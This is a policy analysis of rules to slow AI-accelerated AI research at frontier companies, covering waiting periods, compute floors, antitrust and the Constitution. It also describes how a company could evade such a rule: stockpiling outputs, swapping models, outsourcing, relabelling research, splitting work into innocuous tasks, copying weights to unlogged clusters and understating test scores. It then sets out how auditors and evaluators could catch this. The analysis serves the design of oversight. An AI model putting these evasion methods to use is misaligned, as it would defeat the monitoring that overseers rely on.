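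VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks by pointing out that AI safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. That worry is a reason to regulate small models, so it doesn't help defend a rule that exempts them. Supporters of a frontier-only rule have to argue that small models pose a different danger. A modified small model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, and lawmakers may want a separate rule for that, but its owner can't use it to drive the feedback loop without a great deal of computing power.

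A rule can also change which company is ahead. Suppose company A's lead over company B equals the work either could do in three months without AI. The newest model makes research 1.5 times as fast as without AI, and the previous model makes it 1.2 times as fast. The table shows what happens over a year under four arrangements.

| Who may use the newest model for research | Work A does in a year | Work B does in a year | A's lead after a year |
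|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 18 months | 14.4 months | 6.6 months |
| Both | 18 months | 18 months | 3 months |
| Neither | 14.4 months | 14.4 months | 3 months |
| Only B | 14.4 months | 18 months | None, since B overtakes after 10 months |

A waiting period that covers both companies resembles the third arrangement. It tends to preserve the ranking, as critics fear. But if A currently keeps its best model to itself, as in the first arrangement, the rule prevents A from more than doubling its lead. A would lose more from the rule than B would. The fourth arrangement is Howard's proposal, until B takes the lead and the restriction moves to B.

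Companies that the rule doesn't cover would gain some advantage. A start-up, or a developer abroad, could use A's newest model for research as soon as A released it, while A's own researchers were still waiting. Most start-ups lack the computing power to benefit much from this. A start-up that did grow fast would become subject to the rule on passing $1 billion, possibly just as it was about to catch up. That would benefit the established companies, though a graduated waiting period would reduce the benefit.

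### Whether Anthropic should help write the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but thinks they come second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, the government would make rivals adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already had.

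Karpf mainly criticizes self-regulation. Amodei had cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the law requires them and regulators can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators at an AI company. If they earned as much as the company's engineers, the money would come from people invested in its success. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

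Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture before. In November he replied that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, though he admitted that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who distrusts him has little reason to accept his own account. His change of policy is a better answer, because he now says that only a law can make every company comply. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, also reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. This largely meets Karpf's demand for government enforcement, but not his objection to letting industry leaders shape the law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception"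 for the November proposals outside Anthropic.

The suspicion of self-interest is more useful when applied to each proposal separately. Compulsory embedded evaluators would be a small burden for Anthropic, because it has already let some in, and so would a 14-day wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to explain as self-interest, because the company with the best unreleased model gives up the most. That doesn't prove Amodei's motives are pure, since a leading company that expected its rivals to overtake it might still welcome a freeze. But lawmakers don't have to determine his motives if other people choose the terms, as California's legislators could with SB 27.

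Karpf mentions an alternative from Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. She argues that the FTC could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. This would depend less on the industry's advice. But liability mostly applies after harm is done, and people who fear rapid AI self-improvement expect the worst harm to be irreparable.

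Independent checkers can also come under the industry's influence. Ball warns that private verifiers might become lax or lobby alongside established companies for rules that keep newcomers out. He also worries about the cost for new companies, although financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. Checking AI research would probably cost more at first. A public body could avoid the conflict of interest that Karpf describes by hiring and paying the evaluators itself, but it would struggle to match the salaries at frontier developers.

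### When a developer restricts its customers and exempts itself

Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 reversed the roles, since it limited customers' frontier AI research but not the company's own.

The reasons for a developer-only rule count against this arrangement, which restricted Anthropic's customers but not Anthropic itself. Anthropic could complete the feedback loop, while most of the customers it restricted could not. It could also have restricted its own use of the model as easily as it restricted theirs.

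If other developers' safeguards were weaker, as Anthropic feared, treating them differently would at least reflect a difference in risk. But Anthropic was judging its own competitors, and no one outside the company could overrule it. Any other developer could make the same claim. If OpenAI and Google also filtered their customers' AI research and exempted their own, each would keep its best research tool for itself, and independent researchers would have no frontier model to use for AI research.

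Critics said this would concentrate power, and the first arrangement in the table shows how it could. When A alone used the newest model, its lead grew from 3 months to 6.6 in a year. Suppose that in the second year A's new private model doubled A's research speed, while B's improved tools multiplied B's by 1.5. A would do 24 months of work and B 18, so the lead would reach 12.6 months. A company that far ahead could decide who could use abilities that businesses and governments depend on.

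The example assumes that B can't build an equally good research tool. For now, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's filter alone would not have given it a tool its rivals couldn't match. The greater danger is that a developer keeps a model for its own use by not releasing it, which requires no filter. Unlike the filter, a waiting period reduces that danger, so Anthropic's 14-day promise was a small step towards equal treatment.

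A developer-only rule would also give power to the officials who administer it. An official who could choose a different waiting period for each company could favour one of them. This would be harder if the law set the same terms for every covered company.

### What the Constitution requires

A frontier developer that thought the rule unfair could sue. The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts apply the same principle to the federal government. But for ordinary economic regulation, courts ask only whether a distinction is rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and they let lawmakers deal with one part of a problem at a time. A rule on the few companies that can afford frontier research should pass this test easily, even if the threshold is imperfect. Mark and Scher likewise conclude that restrictions on releasing models are unlikely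 to raise an equal protection problem.

A law that names the companies it restricts would be legally riskier than one that describes them. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. If Congress wrote a rule for "Anthropic and OpenAI", the companies could argue that it was punishing them. That argument would be much weaker if the rule applied to any company whose spending crossed a threshold.

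Substantive due process limits what a law may do, and Mark and Scher expect it to cause no difficulty for AI regulation. Procedural due process requires fair treatment before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. They consider the procedural risk negligible for a system of government approvals, but advise regulators to define what right a company has to develop a model and when that right begins. A waiting period that applies equally to every covered company probably needs no individual hearings. But a company should be able to contest a finding that it crossed the threshold or broke the rule. If the government issued an emergency order to halt a model, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, the company should get a chance to respond soon afterwards.

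Due process also requires a law to be clear enough to obey. Under SB 27, a company could argue that it can't tell in advance which improvements to its models are material. A list of permitted and forbidden uses would help the rule survive such a challenge.

The First Amendment is the least certain part of the law here. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court agreed that his software was speech. On appeal, judges distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the models' weights. They think it probably also protects text that people write with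 a language model.

Whether a restriction is constitutional depends heavily on its type. Banning the publication of AI research, as the draft treaty would, is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A waiting period is easier to defend because researchers could still discuss, write and publish whatever they liked, and would only have to use an older tool. A developer could reply that its code is speech and that the rule limits how its staff write it.

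A frontier developer could also argue that the rule singles out a few speakers. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on paper and ink, partly because an exemption left only a few large newspapers paying it. The comparison seems weak, since the tax fell on the press, while a waiting period limits how companies build a commercial product. But no court has decided the question for AI research. Companies could object separately to compute floors if these forced them to publish their safety research, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech.

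A federal agency could not safely impose any of these rules, including a waiting period, without a new law. Mark and Scher explain that under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise such important decisions.

### Why rivals may need the government's help to agree

Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's approval to slow down. A single company doesn't need it, as Anthropic's 14-day promise shows. But the employees who signed the July statement described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Suppose companies A and B would each accept a 60-day wait if the other did. If only A waits, B can use its newest model two months sooner and may take the lead. So each has a reason to keep going, even if both would prefer that they both wait. A binding agreement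 could solve this, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when Amodei published his first essay on 12 September and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The suit shows why company lawyers might worry about going beyond public statements of support, which are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract would be.

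Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies could begin without one. Officials were hostile to the idea. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out voting for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

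Antitrust specialists are also wary of an exemption, though most of those surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) would welcome official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court rejected safety as a defence. An agreement to delay better AI could fail for the same reason, even if the companies were sincerely concerned about safety.

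Companies can probably cooperate on narrower matters. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, sharing a test for dangerous behaviour restricts competition much less than agreeing on when each company may use its next model. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't solve the problem of enforcement. On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves, but VandeHei and Allen wrote in early December that there was still no real enforcement.

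A law such as SB 27 would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the state and wouldn't need to make an agreement with its rivals. Companies can usually also lobby together for such a law, because the right to petition the government protects joint lobbying even when the result would reduce competition. The subscribers who sued the four companies say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation.

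## How a covered company could evade the rule and how it could be caught

The competitive pressure that stops companies from slowing down on their own would also tempt them to cheat on a law that slowed them all. If companies A and B both have to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, A gains the most if it secretly skips the wait while B obeys. Careful drafting would close some loopholes, but others would stay open unless an inspector could see what happened inside the company.

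### Ways around the rule

A company could do restricted work before the restrictions start. SB 27's limits would take effect on 1 April 2027, so before then a developer could have its newest model write practice tasks, graded solutions and training software, and store them for later. This would weaken a limit on computing power for research, because the company would already have done some of the computing. The AI Futures Project counts such stockpiling among the biggest weaknesses of even a full pause. An auditor could list what the company had in storage on the starting date and count it against the limit.

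During SB 27's 60-day waiting period, a developer can run a new model for customers, testing and safety, but cannot train on its output. That ban ends with the waiting period, so a developer could save the output from each new model and start training on it on day 61. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the wait to the output as well, so that text the model wrote on day 50 could not be used for training until day 110.

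If the wait starts when training ends, a developer could train one model continuously and give its researchers a new version every week. SB 27 closes this loophole by giving every version its own wait, but inspectors would have to tell the versions apart. To help them, the developer could file a cryptographic fingerprint of each version with an auditor. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes completely if a single weight changes. If the developer's servers recorded the fingerprint of the model that answered each request, staff would have to falsify the records to pass off a new version as an old one.

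Two rivals could also swap models. Suppose A and B both finish a model on 1 March and release it the next day. If the rule covers only models a company trained itself, A's researchers can subscribe to B's model and B's to A's, and each company waits one day instead of 60. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule prevents this because it also covers other companies' models. A may not know when B finished training, so a regulator could publish the date each model becomes available for research. A regulator could find most breaches from invoices, and B would have its own records of A as a customer. But if A downloaded an open model and ran it on its own chips, only A would have a record.

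Outsourcing is harder to prevent. Suppose a developer pays a 40-person contractor $30 million to test training methods with the developer's newest model. The contractor spends far less than $1 billion on research, so SB 27 doesn't cover it, and its chips don't count towards the developer's limit. The contractor then gives the developer the best method. A friendly customer or a small subsidiary could do the same. SB 27 forbids the developer to train with anything its own new model generates. That would cover this case, but perhaps not one in which the contractor used a rival's model.

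The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would not stop a contractor from delivering code or a written description of a method. A better rule would treat any research that a covered company requests or pays for as the company's own. Contracts and payments leave records, but favours are harder to trace. For example, a developer could supply cheap chips to a start-up founded by its former employees, who then publish the research it needs. Lawmakers can hardly forbid a company to read published research, so a rule that covers only frontier developers will always have a small loophole.

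Customers can help a developer without meaning to. When a bank's programmer uses a coding agent, the session record contains the request, the agent's attempts and the test results that show which attempt worked, all of which are good training material. A developer could release a new model on the first day of its wait, collect millions of sessions and train the next model on the successful ones. None of its employees would have used the new model for research, and under a compute floor all the computing would count as serving customers.

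The AI Futures Project's ban on training with customer data would prevent this, but it would also stop companies from learning where their models fail. A waiting period would only require companies to delay that training, which SB 27 seems to require already because the sessions contain the model's output. To check compliance, an auditor would need to know the origin and date of every dataset used in training.

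A company could also relabel capabilities research as safety research. If it wanted a model that was better at mathematics, for example, it could start a safety project on teaching models to notice their own mistakes. This would exploit any safety exemption in a waiting period or any compute floor for safety research. Under a compute floor, compulsory publication removes the advantage because rivals get the results too. For a rule on which models researchers may use, the AI Futures Project similarly suggests allowing AI-assisted safety research only on computing power whose results the company has to publish.

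It also considers letting the company keep the work private. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company's best models would gain from it, and the regulator would adjust the floor to match. This would protect trade secrets better, but it would require the difficult judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

Finally, a company could understate what a model can do. Suppose a capability cap bars research with any model that scores above 150. The company tests a new model without tools and with little time to think, and reports a score of 147. Its researchers then use the model with tools and more time to think, which would raise its score to 155. Outside testers could prevent this if they had the same tools as the company's staff and some tests that the company had never seen.

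Even an honest company may judge itself leniently when it is close to a threshold. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. The evaluation group METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a legal limit depended on that threshold, the company should not be the one to decide whether it had been crossed.

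### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to letting them in and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators' job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models.

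Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, are also evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

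A company would breach a waiting period internally, often before releasing the model, so testing the model at release would not reveal the breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about accidents. The attack on Hugging Face happened long before there was a final version for outsiders to test.

An assessor's access limits what it can find, as METR's own work shows. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. An assessment like this can show how capable a model is, but not whether the company's researchers have been using it for the past month.

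The later assessment was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Someone checking compliance with a compute floor or a waiting period would want much the same material. But METR was measuring the speed of research, and it finished a month before Anthropic made its 14-day promise, so the assessment did not test whether evaluators can catch a company breaking such a rule.

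METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, since speeding up rivals would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Under a law, the evaluators could give a regulator the full report in confidence, so the regulator could penalize the company without making its secrets public.

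*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Most importantly, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

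METR's published work partly answers the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. In November, METR disagreed with the company again, over the early-warning threshold. METR can also afford to hire, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But the objection about authority stands, because an evaluator that the company can expel may hesitate to accuse it of a breach. Only a law that makes access compulsory would remove that pressure.

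Such a law would need institutions that mostly don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation and found that the proposal specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or who would do the assessing. The AI Futures Project lists several possible auditors, including government agencies and private firms that the government certifies, as it does college accreditors. Representatives of rival companies could also do the auditing. They would have the expertise and a strong motive to catch cheating, but they are also the people a developer most wants to keep its secrets from.

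### Records of computing power and model use

A company can hide a document more easily than it can hide 50,000 chips. Auditors who know how many chips a company has can compare that number with its log of jobs to look for chip time missing from the log. They can also check the log against network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while chips that serve customers mostly work in small groups. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic between machines, could show which was happening. The AI Futures Project warns that taps could expose customers' private data if auditors used them carelessly.

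Software checks might reveal less of a company's data. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which program they are running. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about its computing mathematically without disclosing the data behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods would be hard for companies to defeat without physically tampering with their own data centres, though it considers embedded auditors sufficient for a domestic rule. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to develop such tools.

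Computing records are best suited to checking compliance with compute floors. They show how much of a company's hardware went to training and how much to running models. They can't show why an agent was running, because an agent that fixes a billing page may use the same chips in the same way as one that designs the next training run.

A waiting period therefore also needs records of internal model use, showing which version answered each request, who sent it and for which project. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report which tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of internal model use goes to models that help build the company's AI. They also suggest updating benchmark results at every major internal release or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points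 out that existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies have to measure.

Usage logs are more sensitive than computing records because they contain the research ideas themselves. From totals of chip time, a rival might learn that a large training run has begun, months before the release. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries of the logs, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. Auditors could also have an AI read the logs, report only suspected breaches and then lose its memory of the rest. The AI Futures Project sees this as a particular advantage of using AI in this role.

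The two kinds of record are most useful together. An engineer could copy a new model to a separate cluster where nothing logged its use. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But the copy would need chips to run on, and those chips would be missing from the computing records or listed under a false purpose.

### Whistleblowers and fines

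Staff know things that logs don't record, such as why a project got its name or what a manager asked for in a meeting. A company that regularly broke a waiting period would need dozens of researchers to stay silent, and many of them care about safety. More than 1,200 people from the industry signed the July statement. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress pass a law to protect whistleblowers. Such protection would put few trade secrets at risk, because a confidential report can be limited to the suspected breach.

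Auditors could also interview staff regularly instead of waiting for someone to come forward. But employees who own shares in the company would lose money if it were punished, so they would have a reason to hide a breach even if they were protected from dismissal. The bigger weakness is that interviews will reveal less as AI agents take over more of the research. Fewer people will know what the research involves, and a breach that once needed 50 researchers might need only three.

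Penalties have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Suppose a two-month head start is worth $500 million to a company and it has a 25% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $500 million/0.25, or $2 billion, for cheating to be unprofitable on average. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to 80%, the fine would only have to exceed $625 million. SB 27's $1 million a day would total only $60 million over a 60-day wait, so whether the bill deters anyone will largely depend on its revenue-based fine, for which the percentage is still blank.

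This trade-off explains why the AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. A company that is fined still keeps whatever it gained from the breach. California's Attorney General could also ask a court for an order, and an order banning the use of the model that benefited from the breach might hurt the company more than the fine.

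### Recognising AI research

All of this assumes that an auditor who sees what a model is doing can tell whether the work is AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is "doable with some iteration". Auditors inside a company have a lot of evidence, since they can see which codebase an agent is changing, which team started the job and where the result went.

Auditors also don't need to classify every session. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a week with a restricted model, and 1% of them are forbidden research. An auditor who reads 300 sessions at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of drawing at least one forbidden session. If the auditor recognises only one in five forbidden sessions, the chance of detection falls to 45% (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰), but reading 1,500 sessions raises it back to 95%. In those 1,500 sessions, the auditor would find about three breaches. If the auditor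 also wrongly suspected 2% of the permitted sessions, there would be about 30 false alarms, few enough to settle by asking the engineers involved.

However, random sampling works only if the logs are complete. A company could also break a research project into small tasks, such as merging two files or speeding up a calculation, that each look like ordinary coding. Some work, like making the computing cluster faster, serves both customers and research, so even a perfectly informed auditor would have to make a judgement that the company could contest in court. The company would learn from every case it lost, so auditors would have to keep changing their criteria.

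The AI Futures Project's confidence seems justified for large breaches. If hundreds of researchers used a forbidden model every day, auditors with full access would very probably notice. A small team that used it carefully might avoid detection for months, but would speed up the company's research much less.

### Policing everyone else

A rule that applied to everyone would, in principle, close some of these loopholes. A developer could no longer evade it by hiring a contractor, because the contractor would have to obey the same rule. But someone would also have to enforce it against millions of other people.

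Most of that work would fall to the companies that provide AI models, but a provider sees only individual requests from strangers. It doesn't know how many chips a customer has, what the customer's other staff are working on or what the code is for. In June 2026 Anthropic could not even verify its users' nationality. An auditor at a frontier developer can settle a false alarm by asking the engineer, but a provider can only block the request or let it through. A customer whose request is blocked can reword it, split it across several accounts or take it to another provider.

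Open models can run on a few chips, with no provider monitoring their use. Barnett adds that nobody could reliably verify that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted. To control how people used such a model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, either to detect forbidden work or to check that the chips ran only approved models. He concludes that stopping anyone from training a dangerous model would take far fewer resources.

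A developer-only rule would expose only the research secrets of perhaps ten companies to auditors, while a general restriction would require someone to inspect the code and plans of every bank, hospital and hobbyist who used a capable model. If each of the ten companies had a team of 20 auditors, and each auditor cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $100 million, about 1% of the $10 billion that ten companies at SB 27's threshold would spend on research. For comparison, the Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models.

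A general restriction would need the same auditors inside frontier developers as a developer-only rule does, because these companies run their own models on their own chips, with no outside provider to filter their requests.

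## Whether the rule would slow AI progress

Even if every covered company obeys a waiting period, the rule slows AI progress only to the extent that the newest model would have sped up research. Nobody knows exactly how large that speedup would be, but a short calculation shows what the delay depends on.

### The delay inside one company

Suppose a company's research goes *s*₀ times as fast with its old model as without AI, and *s*₁ times as fast with its new one. If the company must wait *w* days before using the new model, its researchers do *s*₀*w* days' worth of unaided work in that time instead of *s*₁*w*. After the wait, making up the difference at the new speed takes (*s*₁*w* − *s*₀*w*)/*s*₁ days, so the next model is *w*(1 − *s*₀/*s*₁) days late. The table gives the delay for some invented speeds.

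| Speed with old model → new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 → 2 | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
| 2 → 10 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |
| 5 → 6 | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |

How much a company loses by waiting depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. In the last row, AI has already made research five times as fast, but the new model adds little, so the company loses little by waiting for it. During a waiting period, the company goes without the latest gain but keeps all the earlier ones. The wait therefore has the largest effect when the feedback loop is strong, meaning each model is much better at research than the one before.

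A wait can delay a model by no more than the length of the wait. Every new model has its own wait, so the delays add up, but the total stays modest if only a few models separate today's AI from superintelligence. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or just over two full waits.

The formula holds only if the wait ends before the next model is finished. Suppose the next model needs 100 days of unaided work. Researchers would finish it in 10 days with the new model, which speeds them up tenfold, and in 50 days with the old one, which speeds them up twofold. Under a 60-day wait, they would do all the work with the old model and finish 40 days late, less than the 48 days in the table. They would also start the following model with the old one, which would add to the delay. A company could reduce the delay by rearranging its work. It might start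 a long training run on the first day of the wait, because its researchers need the new model less while the chips are busy.

Few studies have measured the ratio. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If all research gained that much, a 14-day wait would delay research by about six days and a 90-day wait by about 40. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and AI is unusually good at speeding up code. Anthropic had also released at least one other model between the two, so the gap between successive models is probably smaller.

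Ordinary coding may gain much less from a better model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the export controls of June 2026 as a natural experiment. When Anthropic switched Fable 5 off, its users had to go back to weaker models, the best of which scored 10.8 points lower on a test of software engineering. The study compared how often these users' proposed code changes were accepted before, during and after the suspension, with software developers who had never used Fable 5 as a control group. It concluded that the higher-scoring models did not get more work done. The share of changes accepted is a narrow measure, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Still, the result suggests that engineers at a frontier developer would lose very little by using last month's model for ordinary work such as fixing a billing page.

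### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The best evidence on AI research itself comes from the eleven weeks METR's team spent at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) described the same speedup in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, writing that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the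 past year as in the two years before.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests. All of the tests consist of well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work could be slower.

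Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by Anthropic making one big jump with Mythos and otherwise progressing at the old rate, but the unreleased models rule that out. Even specialists were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose models of research speed several of these writers use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

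For a rule on the use of AI, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. A ban on all AI assistance in research would then cut the company's pace by 40%, from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times. A waiting period would slow it less, because researchers could keep using the older models.

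The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at the company described "signs of life". So most of the speed-up so far comes from people working with AI.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI research needs both labour, from people or AI agents, and computing power to test ideas. If computing power is the bottleneck, better agents mostly produce a longer queue of experiments. Then *s*₁ is hardly larger than *s*₀, and a waiting period of any length has almost no effect. A compute floor would still slow the company because it takes away computing power.

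Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour a doubling of progress might require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats a model's ability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more out of each chip. Training compute has kept growing at roughly its old rate, so for overall progress to double, the multipliers must be growing two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it must have increased by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

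She then adjusts for the fact that researchers find the easiest ideas first. A company that moves faster uses up those ideas sooner, so it needs ever more labour to keep up its new pace. Her final guess, which is very uncertain, is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff at the company have informally reported a figure of about 12.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar model, taken from Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power used to run experiments. If compute stays constant, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)).

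This lowers the estimate of how much a waiting period would delay progress. Suppose a new model makes researchers 1.8 times as productive as the old one did, as in METR's pilot. If labour were all that mattered, a 90-day wait would delay the next model by 40 days. In Greenblatt's model, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.8^0.55, or 1.38, and the delay falls to about 25 days. A company that would otherwise finish a model every 90 days would take 115, making it about a fifth slower. If labour couldn't substitute for computing power at all, there would be no delay.

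Tadepalli mainly objects to METR's 80% figure. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, because otherwise their extra ideas go untested. He calculates that if Anthropic did this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. By the same rough arithmetic, a total ban on AI assistance would then cut the company's pace by less than a quarter. He concludes that the evidence favours rules that limit computing power for research.

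In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson. Some economists hold that bottlenecks keep research from speeding up much unless all its inputs grow faster. Davidson argues that METR's finding refutes the strong form of this view, because the pace doubled while only labour grew faster. Shortages of computing power could still slow research later, which he considers the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument.

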